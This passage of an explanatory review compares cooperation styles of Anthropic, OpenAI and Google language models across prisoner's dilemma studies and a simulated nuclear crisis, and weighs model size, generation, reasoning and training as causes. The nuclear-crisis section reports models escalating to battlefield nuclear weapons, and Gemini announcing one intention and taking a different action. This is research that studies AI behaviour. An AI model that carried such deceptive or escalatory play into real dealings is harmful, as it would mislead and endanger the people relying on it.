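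Affonso also compared the text the models wrote while choosing. He counted words, weighted them by how distinctive they are, and gave each model a position based on its vocabulary. A silhouette score between −1 and 1 measures whether a model's text is closer to that of its own company's other models (positive) or another company's (negative).

The Anthropic models had an average clustering score of 0.48. OpenAI's smaller models scored between −0.54 and −0.68, and GPT-4o Mini's text was closer to that of Claude Haiku and the Gemini models than to that of GPT-5 Nano. The score across all the companies was 0.001, which means no clustering. Anthropic's models mentioned "fairness" and "mutual benefit" two to three times as often as other companies' models did.

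Anthropic's models may cluster partly because they were released close together. All six are versions 4.5 or 4.6, while OpenAI's eight span every generation from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. The Haiku models wrote like the Opus models but cooperated about 30 points less, so models with similar wording can play differently.

### Models that write whole strategies

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) concludes that the company matters more than the model generation. The study repeats the procedure of Willis, Du and colleagues, in which aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies written in advance compete until one style is left. Each model wrote 25 strategies in each style, and matches lasted 1,000 rounds.

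Zúñiga Bolívar supports the conclusion by contrasting Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose aggressive strategies took over in up to 77% of runs, with GPT-5.4 Mini, whose cooperative strategies took over in up to 70%. But the 77% comes from populations in which eight of the 12 players started as aggressive and 10% of moves flipped by accident, while the 70% comes from populations with equal numbers of each style and no accidental flips.

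If selection had no effect, aggressive players that start as two thirds of the population would take over in 67% of runs, so Gemini's 77% is ten points above chance. In the same condition, with the same type of prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies took over in 66% of runs. According to the text, only two of the 12 combinations of model and prompt exceeded the starting share, but the published results contain a third, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 70%.

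The next table compares how often each model's aggressive strategies took over when they started with eight of 12 places and no moves were flipped. The "direct" prompt used the language of game theory, the "story" prompt disguised the game as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, and the "revised" prompt told the model to criticise and rewrite its first strategy.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Mini |
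|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12% | 24% | 36% | 22% |
| Story | 32% | 65% | 60% | 46% |
| Revised | 59% | 56% | 62% | 28% |

GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model overall and the Gemini models were usually the most aggressive, which fits the 2025 labels for OpenAI and Google. But the prompt made more difference than the company. Claude's cooperation rate rose 47 points, from 12% under the direct prompt to 59% under the revised one, while the largest gap between two models under the same prompt was 34 points.

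Model generation also mattered in this condition. With the direct prompt, aggressive strategies took over in 66% of runs for ChatGPT-4o and 22% for GPT-5.4 Mini, its successor in the study. That 44-point drop is larger than any gap between companies in the first row. Zúñiga Bolívar stresses a different comparison, in which the three styles started in equal numbers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost identical results, with aggressive takeovers in 4% and 2% of runs.

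Zúñiga Bolívar also cautions against treating the company as the cause of a strategic style. The two Google models sometimes differed more from each other than from other companies' models. Each model translated its own strategies into code, so bad programming by a company's model could look like a different strategic style.

The study measures something different from the 2025 tournaments. Its aggressive strategies were written on request, so a high rate of aggressive takeovers may mean that a model is good at following instructions to be aggressive, or that its cooperative strategies are easy to exploit. Neither implies that the model would choose aggression on its own. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for group games and also found substantial differences between models from the three companies.

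### From the prisoner's dilemma to a nuclear crisis

A style that belongs to a company might also appear in other kinds of games. Affonso's results suggest that a model's cooperation in one game is a weak predictor of its play in some others. Models that often cooperated did not demand a smaller share when bargaining, and Llama 3.3 rarely cooperated but scored near the top on trust.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one by each model against itself. In each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme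 one to represent an accident.

The results depended heavily on whether the scenario had a deadline. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In *Shall we play a game?*, a post about the simulation, Payne (2026) describes "striking parallels" with the styles of 2025, comparing GPT's hope for the best, Claude's flexibility and Gemini's ruthlessness across the two studies. The match is closest for OpenAI's models. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 avoided escalation even while it was losing, much as GPT-4o mini had kept cooperating at p = 75%.

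Under a deadline, however, the median of GPT-5.2's highest escalation level per game rose from 175 to 900 on a scale that ends at 1,000, while Claude's stayed around 850. In 2025, by contrast, Gemini adapted to a short horizon and OpenAI's model hardly changed.

Claude is an even weaker match. It came out as the most forgiving of the three in the 2025 tournaments, but Payne calls it "a calculating hawk" in the simulation, where it used battlefield nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, compared with 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2. The parallel depends on describing the earlier Claude as a flexible strategist instead of a forgiving one.

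Payne calls Gemini "the madman" because it acted erratically and described its unpredictability as a tool. Its actions matched its announcements only 50% of the time, compared with 72% to 75% for Claude and GPT-5.2. Part of this persona came from the prompts, which described the leader of one of the two states as unpredictable. Claude also wrote about its "unpredictable reputation" when it played that leader. But Gemini presented unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, Claude in 14% and GPT-5.2 in none, so the models responded differently to the same instructions.

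Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadlines can't be fully separated from that of the scenarios they appeared in. With four to eight games per cell, a few different outcomes would also change the win rates considerably. The simulation shows that the three models can behave very differently, but it gives only weak evidence that each company's 2025 style carried over.

### The order of the companies across studies

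de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, compared two generations from the same three companies. Their models played 20 rounds against a scripted opponent that was either generous or extortionate. Before the match, the model learned whether the opponent had a cooperative or a competitive reputation, or none, and after each round it saw a picture of the opponent's face.

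Among the older models, Claude 3.5 cooperated most (56.8%) and GPT-4o least (42.9%), with Gemini 2.0 Flash in between. In Affonso's study, Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in only 8.3% of its moves, one of the lowest rates. The same model version can therefore look fairly cooperative or almost wholly uncooperative, depending on its opponents and instructions.

The next table lists the companies from most to least cooperative in seven comparisons.

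| Comparison | Models | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Payne and Alloui-Cros, three-company tournament | Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Anthropic and OpenAI about equal, then Google |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
| de Melo and colleagues, older models | Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI |
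| Affonso, small models | GPT-4o Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google |
| Affonso, larger models | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI first, the others close together |
| Han and colleagues | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic |

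Each company came first in at least one comparison, and OpenAI and Google also came last in several. Small choices can change the order. For example, replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro in Affonso's study would put Google ahead of OpenAI. The evidence for a lasting position is strongest for Anthropic, whose larger models usually came first, but Claude Haiku 4.5 came second in one comparison and last in another.

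### Size, generation, reasoning and training

Of at least four possible causes the studies offer for the differences between models, size has the most consistent effect. The OpenAI Mini and Nano models that Affonso tested allow a fair comparison because they belong to the same generations and faced the same set of opponents. The larger Mini cooperated more than the Nano in both generations, 38.5% to 15.1% for GPT-4.1 and 6.3% to 1.5% for GPT-5.

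*LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma*, a benchmark of more than 100 models, supports the same conclusion. It reports that across about 10,000 repeated games, roughly two for each pair of models, the larger models in a series defected less. The correlation between how often a model defected and how often it won was below 0.5. GLM-4.5 ranked in the top 15 while cooperating often, partly by persuading opponents to settle for a draw, so a model's results also reflected its skill at persuasion.

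Size could therefore explain part of the 2025 results. The tournaments used small models from every company, but they were not all the same size, and the companies don't publish their sizes. Names such as Mini, Flash and Haiku are only a rough guide to size.

Model generation matters too, but its effect differs between companies. OpenAI's small models became less cooperative in newer versions, while Google's became more cooperative. Han and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in 44% to 68% of its moves, far above the 1.5% that Affonso found for GPT-5 Nano. The game and the prompt were different, so it is unclear whether the decline in OpenAI's models has reversed.

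Reasoning before answering is the easiest cause to test, because some models have a setting that turns it on or off. In Affonso's study, the setting made little difference to how often the models cooperated. Turning it on lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation from 39.8% to 39.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 28.5% to 26.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated somewhat more than its ordinary model V3 (36.6% versus 31.0%), but they are separate models.

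Training a model to reason could still change its style in ways that the setting doesn't reveal. Affonso lists GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano as models without reasoning, but Pal and colleagues ran GPT-5 with hidden reasoning. If the small GPT-5 models also reasoned this way, that could help explain why they defected so much.

De Melo and colleagues compared older models without built-in reasoning with Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which have it. The newer models relied more on the opponent's strategy and reputation, and less consistently on its facial expression. They also almost always cooperated in a control game where cooperation earns more whatever the opponent does, which the older models did not do reliably. The researchers acknowledge that the two generations also differ in training data, size and safety training, so they cannot attribute the change to reasoning alone.

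That leaves training methods, which differ between companies. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers train it further with human ratings or written principles. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's use of written principles may explain its models' cooperation, and Payne suggests that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate. Both admit that outsiders can't confirm this. Companies also change their training between versions, so even if training is the main cause, it need not produce a lasting company style.

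Separating these causes would require varying them one at a time. Researchers could test a small and a large model from each company over at least three generations, with reasoning on and off where possible. Every model would need to face the same fixed opponents, with several wordings of the prompt and enough repeated matches to measure how much results vary by chance. A company style would then appear as larger differences between companies than among each company's own models. With only three companies, even this design could show a pattern without proving its cause.

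Open models allow a more direct test of training's effects. Researchers could train copies of one base model by different methods and compare how they play, much as Liu and colleagues made Mistral-7B more cooperative by training it on forward-looking reasoning. Zúñiga Bolívar proposes a similar control for studies of written strategies, in which a single model would translate every company's strategies into code.

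No published prisoner's dilemma tournament appears to include the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (October 2026) still used GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for its prisoner's dilemma. The newest models tested in a related game are probably GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested in a collective-risk dilemma, where a group must contribute enough to prevent a shared loss. Cooperation changed so much between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 that the styles of current models can't be inferred from those of their predecessors.
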